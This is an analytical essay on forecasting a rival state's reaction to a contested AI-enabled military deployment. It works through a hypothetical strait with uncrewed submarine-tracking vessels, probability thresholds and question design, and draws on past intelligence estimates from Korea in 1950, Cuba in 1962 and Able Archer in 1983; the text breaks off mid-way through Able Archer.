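# Forecasting how a rival state will react to a contested AI deployment

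## What is being estimated, and for whom

A reaction estimate is a forecast of how a named rival will interpret a planned move and what it will then do. Governments have long wanted such forecasts before stationing missiles, sending warships or moving troops, because the value of a move depends partly on the rival's response. They now also want them for contested deployments of artificial intelligence (AI), which are uses of an AI system that a rival state objects to and might answer with counter-measures or force. Before a government orders such a deployment, somebody has to judge whether the rival will see it as an act of war, a show of resolve (a state's willingness to accept losses and risks rather than give way) or neither.

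In a hypothetical case, states A and B both claim a strait, and A is considering sending 40 uncrewed vessels into it. Each carries AI software that detects submarines by sound and tracks them. B has been pressing its claim, and ministers in A see the deployment as a way to show that A is staying. But B keeps its missile submarines at a base near the strait, and an officer there could see the vessels as the first step of an attack on B's nuclear forces.

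The officer's worry makes sense because missile submarines give a state a second strike, the ability to retaliate after an enemy has hit first, only while the enemy cannot find them. In a 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer describe how AI-assisted tracking can make nuclear forces seem less dependable for retaliation. In a crisis, that perception can push their owner to act first, even with nuclear weapons. This can happen even if the tracking system has no connection to nuclear arms. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), all nuclear powers will have to assume a higher risk of losing their forces as AI makes submarines and missiles easier to locate.

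B may well fear more than A can actually do. Stefanick (2025) judges that new undersea technology is more likely to protect missile submarines than to threaten them over an extended time. SIPRI likewise expects large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure but sees more danger for small ones, so the size of B's arsenal is worth knowing early. A still cannot dismiss the problem. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warned that rapid technical change may raise the risk of misperception even if the feared capabilities never arrive. A's engineers may know that their software loses a quiet submarine within the hour, but B's planners do not, and will advise their leaders based on what they believe.

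Atlantic Bastion is a real programme close to the invented one. The Royal Navy (2025) unveiled work on it in December 2025. It will connect ships, submarines, aircraft and uncrewed vessels through AI acoustic detection and tie them into a targeting network. The Navy presents it as a defence of Britain and its allies against Russian submarines and threats to undersea cables and pipelines. Russia's submarine fleet has about 64 vessels, including ballistic-missile submarines (Foreign Policy Research Institute [FPRI], 2025). A network that can find an attack submarine near a cable might also find a missile submarine, whatever its stated purpose. Scholars call it a security dilemma when steps one state takes for its own defence make another feel threatened.

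### Intention, interpretation and reaction

Arguments about such a move often confuse what A intends, how B interprets the move, and what B does. A's officials know their own intention best, and they tend to assume that B will read the move as intended and respond accordingly. But Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, writes that a deterrent threat works or fails "in the eye of the beholder". A may hope that the vessels will serve as a costly signal, an act that shows intent because a state without that intent would find it too costly. But the vessels put no sailors at risk, so B may conclude that A would have sent them just as readily if it were bluffing.

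B's interpretation does not determine its reaction either. B may conclude that the vessels are hostile and still hold back, because it expects to lose a fight or prefers to move its submarines quietly elsewhere. It may also decide that A is bluffing and strike for that reason, since sinking an uncrewed boat seems low-risk.

Some made-up figures show what the distinction is worth. Suppose A's analysts give a 30% chance that B will see preparation for an attack, and think that B would then use force against the vessels one time in five. If B sees anything else, they think it would use force one time in twenty. The chance of force is:

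0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.06 + 0.035 = 0.095

The probability that B will shoot is a little under 10%. An adviser who confuses this with the probability that B will think the deployment hostile reports 30%, about three times too high. Counting only the cases where B thinks it hostile gives 6%, which leaves out more than a third of the risk.

Two seizures of American underwater drones show how differently states can handle similar objects. In September 2026 Iran announced that it had captured an American uncrewed submarine in the Strait of Hormuz, and the Pentagon replied that the craft had malfunctioned more than a day earlier (Ali and Brock, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Tehran published pictures and called the capture an intelligence and military success, while Washington described a defective older model without classified sonar (The Indian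 Express, *Iran captures US underwater drone near Hormuz amid ‘biggest wave of attacks’*, 2026). *The Dark Ocean Equation*, by Mukherjee and Grover, contrasts this with China's response nearly ten years earlier, when it seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and promptly returned it after a formal protest. The circumstances were very different, since Iran and the United States had been at war for six months by the time of the Iranian seizure. Neither seizure establishes what the government concerned believed the drone was there to do. Outsiders can often observe a state's reaction, but they usually have to infer the interpretation behind it.

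The reaction A fears most is escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. SIPRI's paper distinguishes three types. Deliberate escalation is intended. Inadvertent escalation is unanticipated, probably because the state crossed a rival's threshold. Accidental escalation results from mistaken or unauthorised acts. A good estimate of B's reaction can help most with inadvertent escalation, because the error there is in A's understanding of B. Accidental escalation needs separate treatment because B is reacting to a move A never planned, such as a vessel ramming a patrol boat after a software fault.

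### Four kinds of contested deployment

The case of the 40 vessels is of the most familiar kind, uncrewed systems in disputed areas. In *Caught in the Undertow*, Baker (2025) looks at uncrewed vessels with both civilian and military uses in the "grey zone" between peace and open conflict. She hypothesizes that these vessels fit poorly with maritime law and that this may contribute to unpredictable escalation. For example, two states that disagree about an uncrewed boat's legal protection could also disagree about whether seizing it is an attack. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) ask whether fighting with autonomous systems would lower the threshold for conflict, since fewer people would die. If so, A could be quicker to send the vessels and B quicker to sink them.

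Another kind of deployment is AI that finds missile forces or feeds the systems that warn of a missile attack. The 40 vessels also belong to this kind, which makes them a hard case. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that AI improves strategic warning and targeting and speeds up decisions, but also brings new vulnerabilities and uncertainty that could increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. A state can provoke a rival with this kind of deployment without moving anything towards the rival's territory. Connecting new software to its own radars and satellites may be enough, if the rival learns of it.

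An AI-run cyber operation may hit equipment that conventional and nuclear forces share, such as some satellites. SIPRI's escalation paper gives the example of a state that uses AI in a sophisticated cyberattack on such a system. The victim may respond as if the attacker had targeted its nuclear deterrent. The attacker may have wanted only to disrupt conventional forces, but the victim has no quick way to confirm that.

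The last kind is a frontier AI project, an effort to build the most capable systems of its day, that a rival sees as a bid for dominance. B would be reacting to its own forecast of power that A does not yet have. Generous and colleagues think a lead of several months could give a state a massive strategic advantage and prompt strikes on AI infrastructure. Whether a rival would go that far is a separate and harder question.

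### Who makes the estimate

Intelligence analysts make reaction estimates, usually in writing and for leaders facing a decision. Military planners make them whenever they choose one option over another because it seems less likely to start a fight. Political advisers make them in conversation. Outside forecasters, who may work for research institutes or take part in forecasting competitions, answer similar questions without access to secrets or a stake in the plan.

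Many such estimates hardly look like forecasts. When the Royal Navy formed its first squadron of uncrewed boats in 2026, Captain Adam Ballard, deputy commander of its surface flotilla, guessed how Russians would react. LondonLovesBusiness' *More reach, more striking power* quotes him imagining their thoughts, "Oh, the Royal Navy's now got these. Okay." He expected a stronger deterrent effect because the Russian navy had seen similar boats sink its ships in the war with Ukraine. His guess is sensible, but the same experience could lead a Russian officer to see the boats as weapons to destroy early. Ballard gave no probability for his view and named no action that could be used to check it.

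A more useful version is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability that something happens if a stated action is taken. An example is "If A sends the vessels, there is a 10% chance that B uses force against them." The forecaster can base that number on a base rate, the share of cases in a reference class in which the outcome occurred. The reference class is the set of past cases judged similar enough to the present one to count. If rivals had used force in 2 out of 20 such cases, the base rate would be 10%. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes, so events given a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time. It is measured over many forecasts, so if B does sink one of the vessels, that alone does not prove the 10% wrong.

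### What AI adds to the difficulty

AI may not need separate treatment here. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that escalation thresholds will still depend on what happens on the ground, such as the target, the damage and the casualties, and that using AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold. This seems right as a starting point, so experience with ordinary warships and aircraft is still relevant. But the study also acknowledges that the speed and opacity of AI systems leave more room for misperception.

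Opacity matters because the capability lies in software that outsiders cannot inspect. B can count 40 hulls from the air but cannot see how long their software can keep tracking a submarine, and A could improve that software overnight without changing anything B can photograph. A could try to reassure B by revealing more, but Lonergan points out that incentives for secrecy make it especially hard to signal AI capabilities by demonstrating them.

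*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes two wargames that bear on how people behave under this kind of ignorance. In a wargame, people or programs play the sides in a conflict and their choices are recorded. These two were held in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. The players acted for a nuclear-armed state whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers scripted the rival to escalate in every round and randomly assigned the players to two groups. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other knew that the rival had AI but not how much it relied on AI to make decisions.

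The groups did not differ significantly in their overall response to the early crisis or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. That counts against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory. A significant difference appeared in the last round, after the rival had launched widespread conventional strikes. Players who did not know the rival's AI capabilities retaliated more forcefully, though still below the nuclear level. Not knowing those capabilities may therefore matter more once fighting has begun. The evidence is limited because only 29 people took part, and CSIS wants more non-American players in future games. The rival also followed a script, so the games cannot show how a real rival would have responded to the players' moves.

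One of those moves resembles A's plan. Players wanted to send extra surveillance into the region, and some worried that the rival's AI-assisted warning system could not distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. Others expected the opposite error, because software trained on past data, with many surveillance deployments and very few wars, would treat the new deployment as routine. Either way, an estimate of how B will interpret A's move may have to cover B's software as well as its officers.

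Because AI systems can act quickly and under loose control, their actions may not reflect a fresh order. O'Connor (2026) explains in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* that underwater drones have to limit contact with their operators to travel far and quietly. If one of A's vessels turns towards B's base, B has to guess whether the turn came from a commander in A, the software or a malfunction. The Atlantic Council expects foreign interference with complex AI systems to be hard to distinguish from system failure, so even A may not know the cause for some time. Lonergan adds that handing decisions to AI undermines reassurance, since a rival cannot rely on a promise of restraint if it doubts that the state making it can call the system back.

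Finally, there are few precedents. The US Navy did not send an uncrewed surface vessel to sea with a carrier strike group until October 2026, and Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the question of what happens to such craft if the ship controlling them is lost. Mukherjee and Grover find that doctrine on human authorisation, attribution and escalation has lagged behind what large underwater drones can do. Generous and colleagues say that states' red lines on AI are unclear. B's government may not have decided yet what it would do about 40 uncrewed surface vessels. If so, A's analysts have no settled policy to discover and have to forecast a future decision.

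## Start from the decision and write a question that can be checked

A's ministers can send the vessels or keep them in port. An estimate of B's reaction is useful to them only if some answer would change that choice, so the analysts should first find out which answer would. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, points out that logically supporting a foreign policy decision requires believing that it is likely enough to succeed for its expected benefits to exceed its expected costs. If ministers send the vessels without estimating how likely B is to react in a given way, their order still implies that they think the probability falls within a certain range.

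### The probability that would stop the deployment

Suppose the ministers value the deployment at 1 unit, whether or not a clash follows, and put the cost of an armed clash with B at 5 units. Write *p* for the chance of a clash with the deployment and *q* for the chance without it. The deployment is then worth:

1 − 5 × (*p* − *q*)

This is positive as long as *p* − *q* is below one fifth, so ministers should stop the deployment if it would raise the chance of a clash by more than 20 percentage points. The analysts put *q* at 5%, so ministers should keep the vessels in port if *p* is above 25%. Only the rise counts, because A runs the 5% risk even without the deployment. An adviser who attributes the whole of *p* to the plan would drop it when *p* reaches 20%, although it is still worth a quarter of a unit at that point.

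The ministers must judge whether 5 is the right figure for the harm, and the threshold depends heavily on it. If they raise it to 50 because they fear that a clash near B's missile submarines could turn nuclear, a rise of 2 points is enough to stop the plan. The analysts would then have to distinguish 6% from 8%, whereas before they only had to judge whether the probability was above or below 25%.

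American leaders had no such number in 1961, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The officer who drafted the report later said the phrase was a warning and the chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. According to Friedman, the head of the Marine Corps thought the phrase meant that the plan should work, and President Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed it.

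Friedman also criticises advisers who compare options only with each other. A's staff might show that 40 uncrewed vessels are less provocative than a destroyer, even though both would push the risk past the threshold. In a review of *War and Chance*, Heard (2019), a CIA officer writing under a pen name, objects that policy-makers rarely reopen a whole policy. That is probably true of A, whose ministers may have already promised to do something in the strait. In that case *q* should describe what they would do instead of sending the vessels, which may still be some form of action.

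Analysts often disagree about *p* and give ministers a range. In 2011 President Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan at between 30% and 95%, and he complained that this left him more confused. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) shows that a range always reduces to a single number when a leader is choosing between actions. If 40% and 80% are equally plausible, the leader should act on 60%. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to state separately how far new information might move the estimate, since that helps a leader decide whether to act or wait.

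Say *p* is 20%, so that sending the vessels now is worth 0.25 units. The analysts expect another month of watching B's base to move *p* to either 10% or 30%, with equal chances. At 10% the deployment is worth 0.75, and at 30% A would call it off and get nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.375 on average, and A should wait if the delay itself would lose less than 0.125. But if the extra month could only move *p* to 18% or 22%, A would send the vessels either way and gain nothing by waiting. Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one probability of disease below which they should withhold treatment without testing, and a higher one above which they should treat without testing.

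### Two forecasts, only one of which can be checked

Because the threshold applies to a difference, the ministers need two conditional forecasts, one with the deployment and one without. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* shows how betting prices could supply both. Traders would buy contracts that pay a dollar if, for example, troops move and war follows. A leader could use the prices to work out the chance of war if the troops move and the chance if they stay, then compare the two.

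The forecasts with and without the deployment have to cover the same outcome. The earlier figure of 9.5% was the chance that B would use force against the 40 vessels, which B cannot do if they never leave port. The 5% covers any armed clash between A and B in the strait. If the vessels are deployed and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one clash is 1 − 0.905 × 0.95, or about 14%, a rise of 9 points. Subtracting 5% from 9.5% would give a rise of only 4.5 points.

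Once A has acted, it can check only the forecast for the option it chose. Smith, writing from inside the CIA in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, says that when analysts estimate how other countries would respond to an American action and the United States does not take it, "we never know whether we were right or wrong". *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that the usual rules for scoring forecasts against outcomes do not produce truthful answers when the decision-maker will carry out only one option. An analyst who dislikes the deployment could put *p* at 60%, the ministers would cancel it, and nobody could show that the 60% was wrong. A's record will also be lopsided, because forecasts above 25% stop the deployment and only lower ones get tested.

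One known remedy is to make the decision partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being carried out, but few governments would do that over a disputed strait. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring forecasters on something observable that stands in for the consequences. A might score them on B's response to a small survey voyage that A will make in any case, though forecasting that response well would not guarantee forecasting the response to 40 vessels well.

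A conditional forecast can also reflect more than the effect of the decision. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on using betting markets to make decisions, gives the example of an American no-fly zone over Ukraine. People betting on the chance of nuclear war if the US imposed one would consider both the risk of American and Russian forces fighting and the possibility that a president who ordered the zone might be inclined to make other dangerous moves. Their estimate would therefore not measure the effect of the zone alone. Hanson thinks such distortions are uncommon and would reduce them by letting decision-makers and their advisers bet too. A's analysts can remove much of the problem by stating in the question that A changes nothing else about its forces in the strait.

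### Choosing the words

The forecasting site Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to define their terms, cover borderline cases, name a fall-back in case a source disappears and leave little room for argument about the result. They also recommend a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event had happened. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" does badly on this test, because states now rarely declare war and may call their fighting a police action.

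A's analysts must first decide whose acts count, because B's president, its naval command and a captain near the base could all react differently. Good Judgment Open's *When will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2025), a forecasting question about China and the Philippines, covered military forces, militia and law enforcement. A's question should cover the same groups, since B, like China, could send a coast guard where a navy would look too warlike. It should also count a captain who fires without orders, because A suffers the consequences either way. For questions about interpretation, the analysts should instead name the people who would authorise a serious response, probably the president and the defence minister.

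The question should specify how many vessels A will deploy, whether they are armed, how far they will stay from the base, whether A will announce them in advance, and whether the tracking software will be on. Forty unarmed vessels that A announces in advance and keeps 50 kilometres from the base are a different deployment from 40 armed ones that appear overnight outside the harbour. If ministers later cut the number to 12, the analysts need a new question.

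**By when?** The window here is 90 days from the planned start, with the same calendar dates for both forecasts. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* requires absolute dates. A 5% risk over 90 days becomes about 19% over a year if it stays constant, so a forecaster who has a year in mind will give a very different number. A short window can miss a response, because B may need months to prepare one. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) wrote 42 checkable questions to test language models on that year's Middle East war, and they warn that some answers may be "not yet" rather than "no". If B has done nothing by day 90, A can't conclude that B won't react later.

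The possible responses by B should not overlap and should cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to 100%. B may well protest on Monday and jam the vessels on Friday, so only its most serious act counts.

| Outcome | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Protest only | Statements and diplomatic notes, or no visible response |
| Unarmed counter-move | Shadowing, jamming, blocking or moving submarines, without gunfire, deaths or loss of a vessel |
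| Force against uncrewed vessels | Firing on, ramming, seizing or disabling an uncrewed vessel of A's |
| Force against crewed forces or territory | Firing on A's crewed ships, aircraft or territory, or killing a member of its forces |

An armed clash means either of the two outcomes involving force. Questions about such clashes usually require a death, but that test can't be used unchanged here because B could sink all 40 vessels without killing anyone. The China–Philippines question required at least two deaths. *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2026), a question about India and China on the same site, requires one, and both the clash and the death must occur within the window.

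Separating the two kinds of force also shows that the 5 units of harm assigned to a clash are an average. Suppose ministers put the harm from losing uncrewed vessels at 2 and the harm from an attack on crewed forces or territory at 11. The average is 5 if two in three clashes involve only uncrewed vessels. If the deployment adds only attacks on uncrewed vessels, a 20-point rise in the probability of a clash adds 0.4 units of expected harm rather than 1, and the ministers should still go ahead.

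A forecasting question should specify whose account will settle it, because rival states may describe the same event differently. In July 2026 the Philippine military released a video that appeared to show a Chinese coast guard member hitting a Filipino sailor with a baton. ACLED's *Are tensions in the South China Sea rising?* (2026) reports that Manila called the incident unprovoked, while Beijing said the sailor's boat came from a vessel that the Philippines had stationed there illegally. A question that relies on "official statements" would have two answers. A 2026 question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative on AI and cyberattacks relies instead on credible reporting, including by major news organisations. That works for events that reach the news, but a collision at night between B's submarine and one of A's vessels might go unreported.

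Metaculus does not let people decide the outcome of questions they wrote, and A's defence ministry should not judge a forecast about its own plan. Even a careful judge needs guidance. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on when restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear what "regularly" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle it. *Systematizing Epistemics* discusses whether to specify every detail beforehand or give a judge general principles to apply as cases arise. A probably needs some of both, because it can foresee ramming and jamming but perhaps not everything B's engineers will think of.

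### Stand-ins for interpretation

These rules work for questions about B's actions but not its beliefs. Smith mentions estimates that a foreign leader was in serious trouble. Nothing much happened afterward, and the analysts might never learn whether they had been right. B's leaders may also never reveal what they thought the vessels were for, and they may not agree among themselves. When a question fails the clairvoyance test, Metaculus advises writers to replace it with several specific, testable ones. Here, those would be about observable proxies for B's beliefs.

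*Changed alert levels* are the most obvious sign. If B's leaders expect an attack, they will probably put their missile submarines on higher alert or send more of them to sea. But they might do the same to impress A, or because an exercise was due. They may also expect an attack and show no visible change, because they are hiding their preparations or worry that a visible alert would provoke A.

*Legal language in official statements* can be more specific. A government that calls the deployment an armed attack and invokes self-defence is claiming a right to use force, which it does not do by calling the deployment illegal. Still, governments choose such words partly for their effect. President Marcos of the Philippines said in May 2024 that the deaths of Filipino troops or civilians would be "very close" to an act of war, according to Janes' *Scenarios South China Sea security report*. His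 words could deter China and still leave him free to decide later, so they are weak evidence of how he would interpret a particular death. The absence of such words can also mislead, because B may believe that an attack is coming but avoid saying so if that would oblige it to respond.

*Private messages* may be franker because the sender has no public audience to impress. But a sender who wants the vessels gone still has a reason to exaggerate B's alarm, and an envoy may not know what the president thinks. Outside forecasters cannot see the messages, so only a judge with access to secrets can settle a question about them.

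Agreement among the stand-ins is limited evidence, because B may raise the alert, invoke self-defence and send a stern message as part of one plan merely to pressure A. The analysts should also forecast how likely each stand-in would be without the deployment. If B normally raises its alert level in one out of five 90-day periods, a new alert after the vessels arrive may be unrelated to them.

### A bad question and its repair

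"Will this be escalatory?" is the kind of question a minister might ask in a meeting. It has no date, no actor and no comparison with keeping the vessels in port. A and B could also disagree about what counts as escalation and both be sincere. A repaired version is longer:

> Suppose A sends 40 unarmed uncrewed vessels into the strait on 1 March 2027, under the plan dated 1 February and with no other change to its forces there. What is the most serious act that B's armed forces, coast guard or militia will take against A in or around the strait by the end of 29 May 2027? Give a probability for each of the four outcomes. A panel from outside the defence ministry, with access to secret reports, will decide the result by 30 June.

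The forecasters answer the question again for the case in which A keeps the vessels in port, with the same dates, outcomes and panel. For each case, the ministers add the probabilities of the two outcomes that involve force, then check whether the totals differ by more than 20 points. Separate questions cover the stand-ins, such as "Will B's president or defence minister publicly invoke self-defence against the vessels by 29 May?"

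The repaired question is still open to "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways", which Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists among the common failures. One of A's vessels might break down and drift until B's coast guard tows it in. B could call that a capture and A could call it salvage, much as Iran and the United States disagreed over the underwater craft in the Strait of Hormuz. The panel needs a rule for this before 1 March, for example that taking a drifting vessel counts as seizure only if B refuses to return it.

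## What past estimates of rivals' reactions got wrong

Few past estimates of a rival's reaction were as precise as the repaired question about the strait. Most gave no probability, and many didn't make clear what outcome would prove them wrong. The United States has declassified several of them along with later reviews, so outsiders can compare what analysts wrote with what the rival did. For the recent cases of Ukraine and Iran, outsiders mostly have to rely on officials' public warnings instead of secret estimates. These warnings are weaker evidence, because an official may warn of escalation to justify a decision already made.

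### Korea, 1950

By late September 1950, American-led United Nations forces in the Korean War had landed behind the North Korean army at Inchon and were driving it back towards the 38th parallel, where its invasion had begun. General Douglas MacArthur planned to cross the parallel and destroy that army on its own territory. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff told him to keep going as long as there was no threat of a major Chinese or Soviet intervention. The plan therefore depended on an estimate of how China would react.

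President Truman received the most authoritative estimate on 12 October, five days after the crossing into North Korea. The CIA's *Critical Situations in the Far East* (1950) stated that China could intervene effectively but that there were "no convincing indications" that it intended to do so on a full scale. It judged such action "not probable in 1950" barring a Soviet decision for global war, and expected China to go on helping North Korea covertly. The State Department, the army, the navy and the air force all agreed.

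The analysts did consider the case for intervention. By defeating the UN forces, China would gain prestige, avoid a common border with a Western-style democracy and keep the electricity it drew from plants along the Yalu River, its border with North Korea. But war with the United States could endanger the new regime's survival and would be extremely costly without Soviet air cover. The analysts also thought that the best military moment had passed. They did not say how much weight they gave each point, so Truman could not tell which had decided their conclusion.

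Plenty of evidence suggested that China might fight in Korea. By 8 September 1950 the CIA estimated that about 400,000 Chinese troops were near the Korean border or on their way to it. Later that month China's acting chief of staff told the Indian ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar, that China would never let American forces reach its territory. On 3 October officials in Washington heard that Zhou Enlai, the foreign minister, had told Panikkar that China would intervene if American forces entered North Korea.

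In *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950*, Cohen thinks people have perhaps made too much of Zhou's warning. An earlier report from Panikkar had been surprisingly mild, and American officials already believed China was involved, so they were asking how far it would go. They also discounted reports from the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, who had an interest in alarming Washington about the Communists, but those reports turned out to be the best warnings. The Joint Intelligence Indications Committee's *Report of Indications of Soviet-Communist Intentions* (1950) shows that the threats carried little weight. On 11 October the committee noted that China had repeated them, and added that it had no new information to clarify what China intended.

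China's leaders had decided to fight on 4 or 5 October, a week before the CIA's estimate. Large units crossed the Yalu on 13 and 14 October, and on the 15th MacArthur told Truman there was little chance of a large-scale intervention. The Chinese attacked on 25 October, badly damaged several South Korean regiments and an American one, and broke off the attack less than two weeks later. On 24 November a new American estimate found no definite sign of a coming offensive. Within three days, 30 Chinese divisions attacked where American charts showed 12, and UN forces retreated about 200 miles over the next two months.

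The analysts' main error was failing to see that Mao, not Moscow, would decide whether China intervened. When the CIA (1955) reviewed its own record, it found that it had discounted Zhou's threats and the troop movements mainly because it assumed that Moscow controlled the decision and did not want a global war. The analysts were largely right about what Moscow wanted. Rose describes how Stalin told Mao on 8 October that he could not provide air cover, and asked him to avoid a large offensive that might bring the Soviet Union into war with the United States. China's Politburo voted on 13 October to intervene anyway.

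The analysts also missed the outcome that occurred. They expected China either to help covertly or to intervene openly and set off a world war. China instead sent whole armies and called them "volunteers", a fiction that both sides tacitly accepted and that kept the war inside Korea. The CIA's reviewers found no evidence that anyone had foreseen this. The estimates often mentioned Chinese volunteers, but the analysts had in mind small reinforcements for North Korean units.

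MacArthur's staff in Tokyo were wrong for a different reason, which Cohen thinks mattered more. They tracked the build-up in Manchuria fairly well but misjudged how well the Chinese would fight. After studying the summer's campaign, they credited air power with much of the damage to the North Korean army, whose divisions needed over 200 tons of supplies a day and by the autumn sometimes received a tenth of that. They assumed that bombing would cripple the Chinese in the same way, but the Chinese needed fewer supplies, moved at night, hid well and attacked at close range with little artillery. In effect, the staff had one comparable case and overlooked how the Chinese differed from the North Koreans.

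People also misread delay. China did not respond at once to the Inchon landing or the crossing of the parallel, and according to the CIA's reviewers, the agency seemed to conclude that China would not respond at all. Cohen suggests that China was slow because North Korea's collapse had surprised Beijing and because moving armies from the southern coast to Manchuria took weeks or months. A's analysts should describe what preparation by B would look like before the vessels arrive, or they will be tempted to count each quiet week afterward as good news.

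The 12 October estimate also made later ones harder to change. Every agency had signed it, and the reviewers remarked that the CIA could not easily contradict it without revising it. When Chinese soldiers began to appear among the prisoners, the CIA suggested that they had come to protect the power plants on the Yalu. Rose notes that it kept to this view after a report that 400,000 troops were about to enter Korea, far more than were needed to guard the plants.

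### Cuba, 1962

Moscow planned the contested deployment in Cuba and had to estimate how the United States would react. American analysts therefore had to forecast what Moscow would decide based on that estimate.

Soviet arms shipments to Cuba rose steeply in the summer of 1962. On 19 September, the American intelligence agencies issued a Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE), a judgement written quickly on one urgent question. *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964), by the head of the board that drafted the estimate, reprints its conclusions. The analysts believed the weapons were meant to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They recognised that medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but wrote that placing them there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date".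 They thought Moscow must realise that an offensive base might provoke an American attack. They considered even a submarine base more likely than missiles.

On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites. Two weeks later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to take the missiles away.

Kent admits that his board "came down on the wrong side" but defends its work. The agencies had collected more than a thousand pieces of information from observers in Cuba over six months. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that could be related to strategic missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have made analysts pause, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had repeatedly proved ground observers wrong, so analysts had good reason to distrust the next report of a large missile.

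On this account the evidence was thin, so the analysts had to rely on precedent. Khrushchev had been careful in earlier crises, and Americans were plainly furious about Castro. Kent explains the error by saying that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He even finds some vindication in the outcome, because the United States reacted as strongly as his analysts had expected. But they had wrongly assumed that Moscow would foresee that reaction too.

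Kent rejects two remedies that critics often propose. The first is to report the worst that a rival could do. He thought that leaders who read such reports would either stop listening or take fright and choose a bad policy. The second is to have a team play the enemy. He describes a service that assembled a mock Kremlin, including some former Communists, who produced flawless Marxist answers that no actual Soviet leader would have considered. He argues that imitating a type of person does not necessarily show what particular leaders will do.

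John McCone, the director of the CIA, had expected the missiles. He told a group of senior officials on 10 August that the Soviets would take the risk, and he kept to this view even though Kent disagreed and early photographs showed no evidence for it. *The Perils of Analysis* (Michael Douglas Smith, 2007) records his dissent, but also notes that some participants recalled him arguing his case poorly and that one scholarly study finds no general lesson in his having been right. We can learn little from one correct dissent without knowing how often McCone dissented and was wrong. But the official estimate could have included his view as an alternative and noted what to look for if he was right.

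Smith mainly criticizes the analysts for never testing the assumption their estimate depended on most, that Moscow understood how angry Americans were. He says they imagined the Soviet leader as essentially a Western rational actor who spoke Russian. They apparently did not consider Khrushchev's actual calculation, which was that even if the United States discovered the missiles, it would not dare to attack once they were ready to fire.

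Even in hindsight, it is easy to misread a rival's motive. Kent speculated that Moscow had seen American resolve weaken after the failed Bay of Pigs landing and the building of the Berlin Wall. Smith, drawing on later historical work, writes that Khrushchev thought the United States aggressive and feared an invasion of Cuba. Either belief could have led Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba, but the two call for opposite American policies. A show of strength might have corrected the belief that America was weak but would have confirmed the fear of an invasion.

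Analysts also gave too much weight to the absence of evidence. *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* mentions that top officials knew Cuba's new anti-aircraft missiles might soon keep American reconnaissance from seeing further developments. Given that risk, a lack of sightings should have reassured analysts less.

The same nested problem exists in the strait. Suppose A's analysts are 90% sure that B expects A to retaliate if B attacks the vessels. If B does expect it, they put the chance of an attack at 5%, and if B does not, at 50%. The overall chance is:

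0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.095

This method gives the same 9.5% as the earlier one. If the analysts are only 60% sure that B expects retaliation, the estimate rises to 23%. Combining that with the 5% background risk, as before, gives about 27%, above the ministers' limit of 25%. A's ministers may find their own determination so obvious that nobody asks whether B has noticed it. Unlike most of what A assumes about a rival, B's expectation of retaliation is something A can influence, by telling B plainly what it would do.

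### Able Archer, 1983

In early November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Tensions were unusually high that autumn because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, the United States had invaded Grenada, and new American missiles were due in Europe. Nobody seems to have given the officers running the exercise an estimate of how Moscow might see it.

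Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and Soviet intelligence stations in the West received orders to report any sign of a surprise attack. American agencies had not forecast this reaction, and they did not learn the full extent of the alert until two weeks after the exercise ended.

The first full estimate was the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities*, issued in May 1984. The analysts believed strongly that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They treated Soviet talk of war as propaganda meant to discredit American policy and encourage peace movements abroad. Their main evidence was that Soviet diplomats had not sounded afraid and that only selected air units, not the armed forces as a whole, had raised their readiness. They inferred from this limited alert that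 Moscow had not expected a NATO attack.

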